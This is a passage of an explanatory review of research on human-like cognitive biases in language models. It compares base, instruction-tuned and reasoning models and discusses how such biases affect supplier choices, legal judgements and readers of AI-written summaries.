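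The third candidate is training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. This should reduce errors on questions that a model can compute, and it might leave preferences unchanged, because preferences have no correct answers. In that case, the gap would widen only because accuracy improved. But when choosing between gambles, a model that has learned to calculate might work out the average payoff of each and pick the one with the highest. Its choices would become less human-like, and the gap could shrink.

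### Before and after instruction tuning

Developers usually start turning a base model into a chatbot with instruction tuning, training it on examples of requests and good responses. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with versions that had gone through this and later steps. The models are now old, but few later studies separate the steps as clearly.

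One of their tests concerned the certainty effect, people's tendency to favour a sure outcome. The first choice is between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The second is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Many people take the $4,000 gamble in the first and the certain $3,000 in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice means that

0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000).

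Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), so the same person should gamble in the second choice too.

Another test concerned belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be other stones. But the conclusion is true, which makes the mistake easy to miss. Whether an argument is valid is an objective question. The control arguments used made-up words, such as "zint" and "thade".

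The certainty score is how often a model chose the safer option when that option was certain, minus how often it did so when that option was not. The belief scores are how much more often a model was right when common knowledge pointed to the correct answer than when the words were made up.

| Model | Training | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
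| GPT-3 DaVinci | Base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | Base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Instruction tuning came with more bias on both kinds of question. From DaVinci-002 to DaVinci-003, which added human feedback, the certainty score rose by 0.43 and the belief scores by only 0.02 and 0.10. This matches the conjecture about feedback, but the comparison covers a single pair of models, and OpenAI has not published exactly how its GPT-3 versions differ. The certainty score also depended on the prompt. DaVinci-003's score fell from 0.67 to 0.43 when the prompt included one example of the answer format.

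The base models may have scored low because they couldn't follow the question, not because they had no bias. A model that can't follow the question will often give the same answer to both versions and score zero. In a related test about choosing products, DaVinci picked the last option almost every time, regardless of what it was. On the logic questions, accuracy and bias rose together across the three GPT-3 versions. Base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the prompt included a few unrelated examples of the format, close to the tuned version's 0.29. The bias was probably already present in base Mistral, and tuning made the model answer the question well enough to reveal it. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples.

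GPT-4 did not continue the trend on every preference question. In the same one-example format, its certainty score was 0.20, against 0.43 for DaVinci-003. It was much more prone to the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes people favour the product it most resembles. When the favoured product was the more expensive one, GPT-4 scored 0.38 and DaVinci-003 0.00. GPT-4's two belief scores, 0.15 and 0.41, were slightly lower than DaVinci-003's.

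### Exchanging the training data

Two years later, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effect of the base model from that of the instruction data. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction sets, Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and Flan, which consists of more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each base model on each set three times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes details such as the order of the examples. They scored the resulting twelve models on 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues.

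The researchers tested whether a model's biases depend more on its base model, such as OLMo, or on its instruction data, such as Tulu-2. They treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. Models with the same base were about 11% closer on average than models with different bases (1.183 against 1.327). Models with the same instruction data were only about 4% closer than models with different data (1.235 against 1.282). Six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had trained showed the same pattern.

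The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but neither explained most of the variation. On a scale from 0 (no grouping) to 1 (perfectly separate groups), grouping the models by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. These results support the conclusion that biases come mainly from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, only in the sense that pretraining had the larger of two small effects on the overall pattern.

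Individual biases could behave quite differently, as the average scores for four of them show.

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Scores on the first three biases group by base model, while loss aversion scores group by instruction-tuning dataset, with both Tulu-2 models scoring higher than both Flan models. A few of the 32 biases could show such a pattern by chance, but the loss aversion result is a reason not to assume that pretraining fixes a model's attitude to risk.

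Chance differences between training runs also had large effects. The three T5 models trained on Flan scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 for the endowment effect, although all three had the same accuracy (51%) on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. A developer could train a model twice in the same way and get equal knowledge but opposite biases. Studies that compare one older model with one newer one can't rule out chance as the cause of a difference in bias.

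The experiment does not show that human writing is the source either, because OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in the text they learned from. Before tuning, both scored close to zero on the certainty effect. After their original tuning, OLMo scored −0.13 and T5 scored 0.17, so tuning did not always make a model more human-like. The exchange also involved no human feedback, so it did not test Bini and colleagues' conjecture.

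### Following an anchor through a model

Researchers can also look for a bias inside a model. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, they used 100 factual questions with nine numerical options each. Every prompt began with an irrelevant slot-machine result, which was either a low or a high anchor. In the control prompts, a string of Xs replaced the number. The team tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured

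m = token score of the correct answer − token score of the anchor.

A lower m means that the anchor competes more strongly with the correct answer.

Instruction tuning did not reliably reduce the anchor's effect on the models' estimates. In Qwen, high anchors moved the average estimate by 13% of the range of options before tuning and 20% after. In Llama, the shift fell from about 4% to 2% for high anchors but rose from about 4% to 6% for low ones. These questions have right answers, so the result counts against the idea that each stage of training brings a model closer to the facts.

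To find where the anchor has its effect, the researchers treated the model as a network of components joined by connections. They first estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in m. Then they ran the control prompt, kept the internal values of the highest-ranked connections, and replaced the values everywhere else with those from the anchored prompt. If the chosen connections carry the anchor's influence, m should stay close to its control value. They calculated

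recovery = (m with chosen connections kept − m with everything replaced) / (m in control − m with everything replaced).

Suppose m is 5 in the control run and 3 when all the values come from the anchored run. If keeping the chosen connections gives 4.8, the recovery is 1.8/2, or 90%.

Keeping the top 5% of connections recovered more than 85% of the difference in six of eight cases, and the lowest figure was 41%. Random sets of the same size recovered almost nothing. About two-thirds of the top connections for low anchors were also top connections for high anchors, and each set worked fairly well for the other type of anchor. Connections transferred less reliably between base and tuned versions. For low anchors in base Qwen, the model's own top connections recovered 92% of the difference, while those identified in the tuned version recovered 29%.

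The researchers changed internal values and observed the effect on the token scores, so this is causal evidence about how a model produces an answer, but it doesn't show which part of training created the connections. The base models already responded to anchors, so instruction tuning can't be the only source of the effect, though it changed which connections mattered most. The same connections might also carry numbers that a model should use, such as a budget in a question about holidays. Comparing anchors with useful numbers would show whether anchoring has its own connections, and a similar test with lotteries would show whether preferences depend on different ones.

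### Mathematical training and choices between gambles

The best evidence against a widening gap comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compared 20 models on risky choices. The researchers gave the models and 360 Americans three pairs of gambles, varying the order of the options and whether the outcomes were described as gains or losses. Some prompts stated the odds, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. The researchers compared all the answers with those of a hypothetical person who always chooses the gamble with the higher average payoff.

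The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that chooser's. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. None of these models closely resembled people, as the highest correlation with the human answers was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The reasoning models were further from people than the conversational ones were.

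Among open models, the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematics was much closer to maximising average payoff than the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo 3 7B differed from their conversational versions in the same way. These comparisons support the prediction that a model trained to calculate will also calculate when asked to choose.

Ge and colleagues also tested open models after successive stages of training. One stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the preferred answer in each of many pairs, and another rewarded answers that a program could check. Neither had a systematic effect. The researchers suggest that the difference arises earlier, when models learn from example responses. Because direct preference optimisation resembles training on human feedback, this is evidence against human feedback as the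 main cause, but it is imperfect evidence because the preferred answers can come from other models instead of human raters. The findings also suggest that examples of worked reasoning may matter more than rewards for correct answers.

Size had a separate effect, with larger models tending to resemble both people and the payoff maximiser more closely than smaller ones did. Bini and colleagues, who tested no reasoning models, could therefore be right that larger conversational models choose more like people, even if training for reasoning makes choices less like people's.

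Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for a general claim, and Ge and colleagues chose pairs on which people usually don't pick the gamble with the highest average payoff. Maximising that payoff is also just one attitude to risk. The reasoning models' choices hardly changed when the order or description changed, which is stronger evidence of rationality.

Even that result may depend on how far apart the options were in value. A statistical model fitted to the choices included a parameter for how decisively a chooser responds to differences in value between gains. This parameter was between 815 and 1,000 for the three reasoning models, but between 27 and 221 for the conversational ones. A fixed bonus for the first option would rarely change the choice of such a decisive language model, so the reasoning models could still have that bonus, and it could affect their choices when two gambles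 are nearly equal.

Stating the odds also made expected payoffs easier to calculate. When the prompts listed past payoffs instead, the open reasoning models moved much further from the payoff maximiser's choices, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little. Part of this shift might be reasonable. If a gamble has a 70% chance of paying $100 but pays in 15 of the 20 rounds shown, someone who sees only the record should estimate its value at about $75, not $70, and might prefer it to a certain $72.

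### Preferences that remain after calculation

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) also found in *Sparks of Rationality* that reasoning moved choices towards the highest average payoff. Models that wrote out their thinking broke fewer rules of rational choice, such as transitivity, than models that did not. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, accepted gambles when the average payoff exceeded the sure amount, refused them otherwise, and showed little loss aversion.

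Calculation did not remove every human-like choice. Qwen3-4B usually preferred a bet with known odds of one half to a bet with unknown odds and the same average payoff. Comparing averages gives no reason to choose either bet, so a default preference can affect the choice. This suggests that reasoning replaces human-like preferences mainly when the options have different average payoffs.

Other answers were neither human-like nor sensible. Qwen3-4B showed a reversed endowment effect, setting lower selling prices than buying prices for the same objects. If it bought a mug for $10 and sold it for $8, it would lose $2 each time. It also set lower compensation for longer waits, but the larger Qwen3-8B did not.

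The models more closely followed instructions to imagine an emotion when reasoning was on, and a prompt describing mild fear made them refuse every gamble. A few words about mood may therefore stop a model from maximising average payoff, even if it does so by default. Tak and colleagues consider this useful for simulating people but risky in systems that give advice.

### When written reasoning makes answers worse

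For the gap to widen, models must also get better at objective questions, and reasoning doesn't always help with those. It does help with problems like the bat and ball. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), ChatGPT models solved more trick puzzles when they could write out their working than when they were told to answer as briefly as possible, though they solved most of them either way. But *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) cites a study by Sprague and colleagues in which reasoning mainly improved results on mathematical and symbolic tasks, with little or no gain on most others. It also cites work by Stechly and colleagues in which extra steps made planning worse when the model had no way to check its plan.

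In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such failures in six tasks on which thinking makes people perform worse. In an artificial-grammar task, for example, participants see sequences that follow a hidden pattern and judge whether new sequences fit it. People often do better by relying on a general impression than by trying to state the rule. Step-by-step reasoning lowered models' performance on this task, on visual recognition, and on sorting items by a pattern with exceptions.

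All three tasks have right answers, and in each the useful information seems hard to put into words. A model that writes down a simple rule may then apply it to the exceptions too. But models and people may do worse for different reasons. People have limited working memory and can find a face hard to describe, while a model can reread everything in its prompt. On the other three tasks, thinking in words makes people worse, but Liu and colleagues found that reasoning maintained or improved the models' performance. Human results are therefore only a rough guide to where a model might fail.

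More recent results are also mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about what someone meant in a social situation but hurt on some questions about wording and everyday physics, because the model sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer thinking was associated with more errors on questions about other people's beliefs. Hard questions could cause both, but limiting the thinking reduced the errors, which suggests that the length itself caused some of them. These results are consistent with Kraishan's finding that higher thinking limits did not reliably reduce bias.

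### Results that would confirm or refute a widening gap

A fair test would give several generations of the same model family new questions, some with right answers and some about preferences, with options matched for closeness across the two kinds. It would include estimates that a model can neither look up nor calculate. Ideally, each version would be trained with several random seeds, though only a developer could afford that.

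The gap would widen in the sense that Bini and colleagues describe if models made fewer human-like errors on objective questions and more human-like choices on questions of preference. If their choices stayed the same, any widening would come only from better accuracy. If their choices moved towards the highest average payoff, as they did in the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested, the gap would shrink unless errors on the objective questions fell even faster.

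Testing the role of human feedback requires a different experiment. A developer could train two versions of the same base model, one on ratings from cautious people and the other on ratings from people who care only about average winnings. Both groups would rate responses to the same questions and be equally accurate. If feedback is the cause, the two versions should differ in their choices between gambles but not in their answers about facts. If they make the same choices, the cause is more likely to be the base model or the example responses used in training. For now, the evidence that greater capability makes choices more human-like comes mainly from conversational models released by 2024. Results from reasoning models tested since then mostly suggest the opposite when the odds are stated.

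## Using models in decisions that mix facts and preferences

Many practical decisions involve both a question with a right answer and a question of preference. For example, a company choosing a supplier has to estimate how often each one delivers late, which it can check against delivery records, and decide how much late deliveries matter to it. An error in the estimate can change the company's choice in a way that looks like a difference in preference.

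### A choice between two suppliers

Supplier A charges 100,000 for an order and is late 2% of the time. Supplier B charges 90,000 and is late 10% of the time. If a late delivery costs the buyer L, an order costs 100,000 + 0.02L on average with A and 90,000 + 0.10L with B. B is therefore cheaper on average if

L < 10,000 / (0.10 − 0.02) = 125,000.

Suppose the buyer asks a model for advice, and an anchor lowers its estimate for B from 10% to 7%. The anchor could be A's 2%. Giving it a weight of 0.375 and the correct 10% a weight of 0.625 produces an estimate of 7%, and people usually give anchors slightly more weight than that. The threshold for L then rises to 10,000/0.05, or 200,000. If L is between 125,000 and 200,000, the model recommends B although A is cheaper on average. At an L of 150,000, the mistake costs the buyer an average of 2,000 per order.

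Someone who sees only the recommendation might conclude that the model is relaxed about risk. A model with correct estimates that counted each late delivery at 62.5% of its real cost would also have a threshold of 200,000, because 10,000/(0.08 × 0.625) = 200,000. The two models would make the same choices between these suppliers, the first because of a factual error and the second because of its default preference.

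Two biases can also cancel out. If a model estimates 7% for B but overcautiously counts late deliveries at 1.6 times their cost, its threshold is 10,000/(0.05 × 1.6), which is the correct 125,000. Testing its choices would reveal neither bias. If its developer then removed the anchoring but not the caution, the threshold would fall to about 78,000 and the model's advice would get worse.

### Using models only where there is a formula

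In Live Science's *AI is just as overconfident and biased as humans can be*, Yang Chen, lead author on the study of 18 biases in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, recommends GPT for "areas where you'd already trust a calculator". He advises managers to be careful with decisions driven by preferences.

This advice is safe but leaves the model little to do. A model given the 2% and the 10% will probably calculate the threshold correctly, but a spreadsheet can do that too. Estimating the 10% is harder. If B was late with two of its last 20 deliveries, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 1% to 32%. At 1%, B is both cheaper and more punctual than A. At 32%, B is the better choice only if a late delivery costs less than about 33,000. No formula removes this uncertainty, which is far larger than the three-point anchoring effect.

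The advice also assumes that the model recognises the formula. Small models may not do so if the problem is embedded in a short story, as in Jhang's experiments. But newer reasoning models mostly choose the gamble with the highest average payoff when the prompt states the odds, so a complete ban on preference questions may be too strict for them.

In the INFORMS press release, Tracy Jenkin, a co-author of the study, tells managers to compare models on the decisions their own companies make and to repeat the tests regularly. GPT-4's answers to the four-card puzzle and the gain and loss problems differed between the two main studies, so a company can't assume that last year's results still apply to the model it uses.

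### Stating the trade-off

People who regard many human-like choices as preferences instead recommend telling the model what the user wants. A prompt such as "A late delivery costs us 150,000, and we want the lowest average cost" turns a question of preference into one with a right answer. A developer can also train a model to have a particular attitude to risk, but then every customer gets the same attitude.

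Bini and colleagues tested a much vaguer instruction. They began the prompt with one sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Across their twelve models, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and by 3.3 points on objective ones, but only the first increase was significant at the 5% level. Telling the models to think of themselves as real-world retail investors lowered the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points.

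The "rational investor" sentence also changed how the models described their own answers. On preference questions, the share of answers with reported confidence above 0.9 rose by 6.6 points, and the share with reasoning labelled analytical rose by 11.4 points. Bini and colleagues interpret this as a sign of how the instruction works. But a model told to act as a rational investor might call its reasoning analytical to fit the role, so these labels are weak evidence of how it reached the answer.

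The small effect is not surprising, because telling a model to be rational doesn't specify a trade-off. Under expected utility theory, both cautious and bold investors can be rational. A buyer who tells a model to be rational about the two suppliers still hasn't told it what a late delivery costs.

Bini and colleagues then tried two longer prompts on three of the preference questions. The first added a four-step procedure:

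1. List the possible levels of wealth after each choice.
2. Give each level a utility, using a function in which extra money matters less as wealth grows.
3. Multiply each utility by its probability.
4. Add up the results and choose the option with the highest total.

The procedure did not reduce bias. When the second prompt added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 findings and told the model to avoid the mistakes they describe, rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20.

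Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information got in the way. The answer format may also have mattered, because if they kept their standard template, which asks for the choice before the explanation, the models had to choose before writing out any of the four steps. Doing the arithmetic first removed a framing effect in Jhang's tests, so a buyer should ask for the calculation first and the recommendation last. Adding an untested description of human biases to the prompt is risky, at least with models like those in the study, which date from 2022 to 2024.

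### Separating estimates from weights

A buyer can also ask the model only for estimates and not for a choice. The model estimates how often each supplier will be late, the buyer decides what a late delivery costs, and an ordinary program combines the numbers. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, irrelevant cues mainly affected the models' recommendations, not their estimates, so using those estimates to calculate the best investment separately would have avoided most of the cues' effect.

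This method shows the buyer the estimate, which the buyer can compare with delivery records, but it does not correct an anchored estimate. It also shows how accurate the estimate must be for the decision. In the table, A's rate stays at 2%.

| Estimate of how often B is late | B is cheaper if a late delivery costs less than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 333,000 |
| 7% | 200,000 |
| 10% | 125,000 |
| 13% | 91,000 |
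| 20% | 56,000 |

A buyer who would lose 50,000 from a late delivery should choose B in every row and doesn't need to argue about the estimate. A buyer who would lose 150,000 needs to know whether the rate is closer to 7% or 10%, and should look for better data before ordering. Even a buyer who can't say exactly how much a late delivery would cost may be sure the cost is well below 56,000 or well above 333,000.

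The model should estimate each supplier's rate in a separate request, without seeing the prices or the other supplier's figure. Otherwise A's 2% might become an anchor for B. An anchor that gets the same weight in both estimates, whatever its value, also shrinks the difference between them and makes the cheaper supplier look better. For example, if the prompt mentions 50% and the model gives it a weight of 0.375 each time, the estimates are 20% for A and 25% for B. Both are much too high, and the difference between them is again five points, so the threshold is again 200,000.

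Separate requests can produce contradictory estimates, because some models break the conjunction rule when they see related statements one at a time. A model might give a 5% chance of a late delivery caused by a port strike and, in another request, a 4% chance of a late delivery for any reason. A program can check for such contradictions. Asking for several estimates in one response and averaging them is a less reliable remedy, since it increased some errors in Jhang's study.

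### Changing the order and the description

The research on order effects and framing suggests a simple check. The buyer writes four prompts, one for each combination of supplier order (A first or B first) and description of B (late 10% of the time or on time 90% of the time). If the model recommends the same supplier in all four, neither the order nor the description decided the recommendation.

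If the recommendations differ, the model probably rates the options as close. The difference may be harmless. When a late delivery costs exactly 125,000, both suppliers cost 102,500 on average, and a buyer who cares only about average cost can take either. But a model with wrong estimates will also be wrong about which options are close. If it estimates that B is late 7% of the time, it should be most sensitive to the order of the options when L is near 200,000, where A is actually 6,000 cheaper on average.

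The check also misses any bias that affects all four prompts equally. If each one contains the same misleading number, the model may recommend the wrong supplier four times. The buyer can detect anchoring only by removing the number or replacing it with a very different one. Telling the model to restate the number before answering reduced anchoring only slightly in Kraishan's experiments.

### Correcting different kinds of bias

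Huang and colleagues found in *CogBias* that instructions against bias work well for some biases and badly for others. The table gives their average results for GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

| Kind of bias | Example | What the score measures | Change with a debiasing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Anchoring, sunk costs | Agreement with the answer given without the misleading detail | −4.4% |
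| Information processing | Order of two items in a comparison | Correct choices | −1.1% |
| Social | Stereotypes in ambiguous stories | "Cannot be determined" answers | +5.9% |
| Response | Picking the first option in a survey | Independence from position | +40.5% |

The large improvement in the last row is less exact than it looks. The score is highest when a model picks the first option half the time, but many of the questions have more than two options. A model choosing at random would pick the first one about 37% of the time and score only 0.74 out of 1. The judgement score compares the model's answer with its own answer to a control version, so the fall of 4.4% means the answers became less stable, not necessarily less accurate.

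For the supplier decision, these results suggest it is worth telling the model to ignore the order of a list. They give no reason to expect a warning about anchors or sunk costs to help.

Huang and colleagues also tried to correct bias inside the two open models, by a method known as activation steering. For each kind of bias, they wrote pairs of prompts, one encouraging the model to trust a mental shortcut and the other telling it not to. They recorded the model's internal values for both and averaged the differences to get a direction, v. While the model answered new questions, they changed its internal values h to

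h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the correction. The share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%.

Steering lowered Llama's average score on 25 tests of general ability by less than one point, but it lowered Qwen's by 19 points when the researchers corrected judgement biases and by 11 when they corrected information-processing biases. Steering in random directions also reduced bias, and the directions the researchers had calculated did only 1.6% better. Most of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model, not from removing something specific to the bias. The researchers also tried 31 strengths at three places in each model and reported the best combinations, which tends to make a method look better than it will be on new questions. Steering is not yet reliable enough for a company to use in real decisions, and it can't be used at all with models whose internal values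 are private.

### Evidence from courts and lenders

Legal decisions mix facts, rules and values. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 American federal judges. A driver from one state had severely injured his passenger in another, and a court had put her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. The judges had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps such damages at $250,000, or the law of Nebraska, which has no cap.

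The correct answer depended on where the court was. Wyoming has a strict rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both the driver and the passenger lived. They made eight versions of the case by varying the court, the place of the accident and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic.

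Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 each of the eight versions 25 times. It followed the law in all 200 answers, while the judges followed it in 52% of their decisions, or 61% if each version counts equally. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and only older models without reasoning did worse than the judges. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges significantly favoured the sympathetic party.

However, the judges' departures from the law followed a pattern. The law required 46% of them to apply the cap, but only 31% did. Posner and Saran suggest that many thought it unjust for a badly injured woman to receive a third of what she had lost. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. If so, many of the judges were answering a preference question, how much weight to give to full compensation, while the researchers scored them on an objective one. The South Dakota standard also gives judges some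 discretion, so not every departure from the expected answer there was a mistake. GPT-5's perfect score is strong evidence that it can apply a stated rule to a long case file, but not that its decisions are more just.

In their earlier paper, *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran tested GPT-4o and other models on a war-crimes case. Sympathy for the defendant influenced professional judges but had little effect on the models or law students. The weaker effect on the models is an advantage if sympathy is a bias, but a disadvantage if mercy is part of a judge's job.

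Models are less dependable when a dispute has no clear answer. Posner and Saran cite an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in a set of invented legal disputes. Some models gave different answers to the same question in up to half of the cases, even at temperature zero. If the two sides were closely matched, very small differences between runs would be enough to change the model's answer.

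*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compared five models from 2025 with published results for people. The study used only about ten answers per prompt, so the figures are rough.

| Detail changed in the story | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| The company being sued is prestigious | Damages 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3.0 times as high |
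| The thief is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence 8 months longer | 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| The expert witness comes from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence rated 1.5 points more likely out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points more likely |
| A classmate breaks the person's iPad | Moral character rated 0.5 points higher out of 9 | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |

Prestige generally affected the models less than it affected people, and the models tended to judge victims more favorably than people did. Some of these details may be relevant, since a prestigious company is often richer and a court that wants to deter it may reasonably order it to pay more. The variation between runs is more worrying than the averages, because it would matter more to both sides than the company's reputation. In the discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded between $20 million and $325 million.

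Bini and colleagues cite Bowen and colleagues (2025), who found strong racial bias in models' mortgage decisions. Prompts requiring unbiased decisions reduced this bias. They may have worked better than the "rational investor" sentence because they named something the models should ignore. The same approach did not remove anchoring in Lou and Sun's tests. Models also show order effects in hiring, and Petrova describes clinical biases that are often larger in models than in doctors. Models are therefore not consistently more or less biased than professionals. They did best in the Kansas and Nebraska case, where the prompt contained the rule and all the relevant facts.

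### How users influence models

Real users rarely send a single, carefully worded question. A buyer might first write that B has always been fine and that the risk of delay sounds exaggerated. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested whether such remarks make models more biased. The researchers took decision problems covering nine biases from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues and had a language model write 24,300 user messages, each expressing one of the biases.

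The researchers gave each model every problem in three ways: on its own, after a neutral message from the user, and after a biased message. They measured the size of the bias, ignoring its sign. The table gives the averages for four of the eight models.

| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
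| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

Biased messages increased the bias in six of the eight models, compared with no message. But in six models, including Llama and GPT-4o, the neutral message produced a larger bias than the biased one, so most of the increase came from having any earlier message. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that training makes models resist a bias that a user expresses openly.

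The scores may also have risen because the models' answers became less stable. Random answers score highly on unsigned measures like this one, so a model's score will rise if a longer conversation makes its answers more erratic, even if they don't move in any particular direction. Signed scores would help separate the two explanations.

A user's bias did not specifically induce the same bias in the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a message expressing one bias changed that bias about as much as messages expressing other biases did, and the other seven models gave similar results. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time or cost of a task, was the only bias that grew in all eight models, while anchoring hardly changed.

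A model that has become more optimistic about schedules may underestimate a supplier's delays. The messages expressed general attitudes, however, and a false figure might be more dangerous, especially if it is attributed to a reliable source. Such figures misled some of the models in Jhang's study, so a buyer who writes "our auditors put B at 5%" could get a lower estimate from a model that would have ignored a random 5%. The buyer should ask for the model's estimate in a new conversation, before mentioning any opinion or figure.

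### How models influence readers

Models can also influence the people who use them. A buyer with 300 reviews of supplier B will probably read a summary, which may give a different impression from the reviews. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four older models summarise product reviews and news interviews. About 22% of the summaries had a different tone from the original, for example neutral instead of positive, and about 6% followed the beginning of the text noticeably more closely than the middle. The figures are 26% and 10% in the later version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, which covers five model families.

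Some of these changes may be errors by GPT-4o mini, the separate model that classified the tone of each text. Most were also mild. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, and only 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries turned a negative review into a positive one.

The later version added an experiment with people. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary than after reading the original review. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, the 70 participants said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading the summary and 52% after reading the review. That is an increase of 32 percentage points, or about 60%, rather than 32%.

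For this experiment, the researchers looked for extreme cases, such as summaries that made clearly negative reviews positive, according to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*. Such changes occurred in about one summary in 50 in the earlier tests. The experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can change many people's decisions, but an ordinary summary probably changes far fewer.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied when summaries have the most influence. They showed 278 people four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants read the product description, then either a summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. At each stage, they rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The researchers edited the summaries to be positive or negative but kept the features they mentioned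 the same.

On average, a summary moved people's attitudes by 0.64 points on a five-point scale in the direction of its tone. The shift was about 0.9 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews moved attitudes by about 0.7 points more than the summary did. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, although the summaries sometimes had more influence on their judgements.

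Changing one's mind after reading new information is reasonable, so the shift of 0.64 points is not itself a bias. The effect of order is harder to justify, because everyone had seen both sources by the end. A buyer who wants to limit this effect can read a few original reviews before the summary.

A summary can also pass on manipulation in the reviews it draws from. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* reports that Amazon's summaries gave fake reviews too much weight. After Amazon introduced the summaries, sellers who manipulated their reviews rose further in the sales rankings than their competitors. If a buyer reads such a summary and repeats its claims in a question to a chatbot, the distortion can affect the decision again through the chatbot's answer.

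### Comparing models with people

A model's bias is a reason to avoid the model only if the alternative is better. The alternative is usually a person, and people also anchor, respond to framing and dislike ambiguity. Liu cites an experiment in which rolls of rigged dice influenced sentencing decisions. A company that rejects a model for estimating 7% instead of 10% may return the decision to a buyer who would have made a larger mistake.

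In the supplier example, suppose an experienced buyer hates delays and always chooses A, while a model with the anchored estimate of 7% chooses the supplier that looks cheaper on average. Which of them chooses better depends on the cost of a late delivery. If a late delivery costs 50,000, the model is right and the buyer wastes 6,000 per order. If it costs 150,000, the buyer is right and the model wastes 2,000 per order. If it costs 250,000, both choose correctly. Comparing the money each loses on each kind of order would show which of them to trust, while counting their biases would not.

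In practice, the company is more likely to use a buyer and a model together. If the correct figure is 10% and both estimate 7%, averaging their estimates leaves the error unchanged, but if the buyer estimates 7% and the model 13%, the average is correct. A model with human-like biases therefore does little to correct a person's estimates, even if its errors are no larger than the person's. A model with a different or reversed bias could be more useful, provided the buyer weights both estimates equally instead of accepting the one that sounds more confident.

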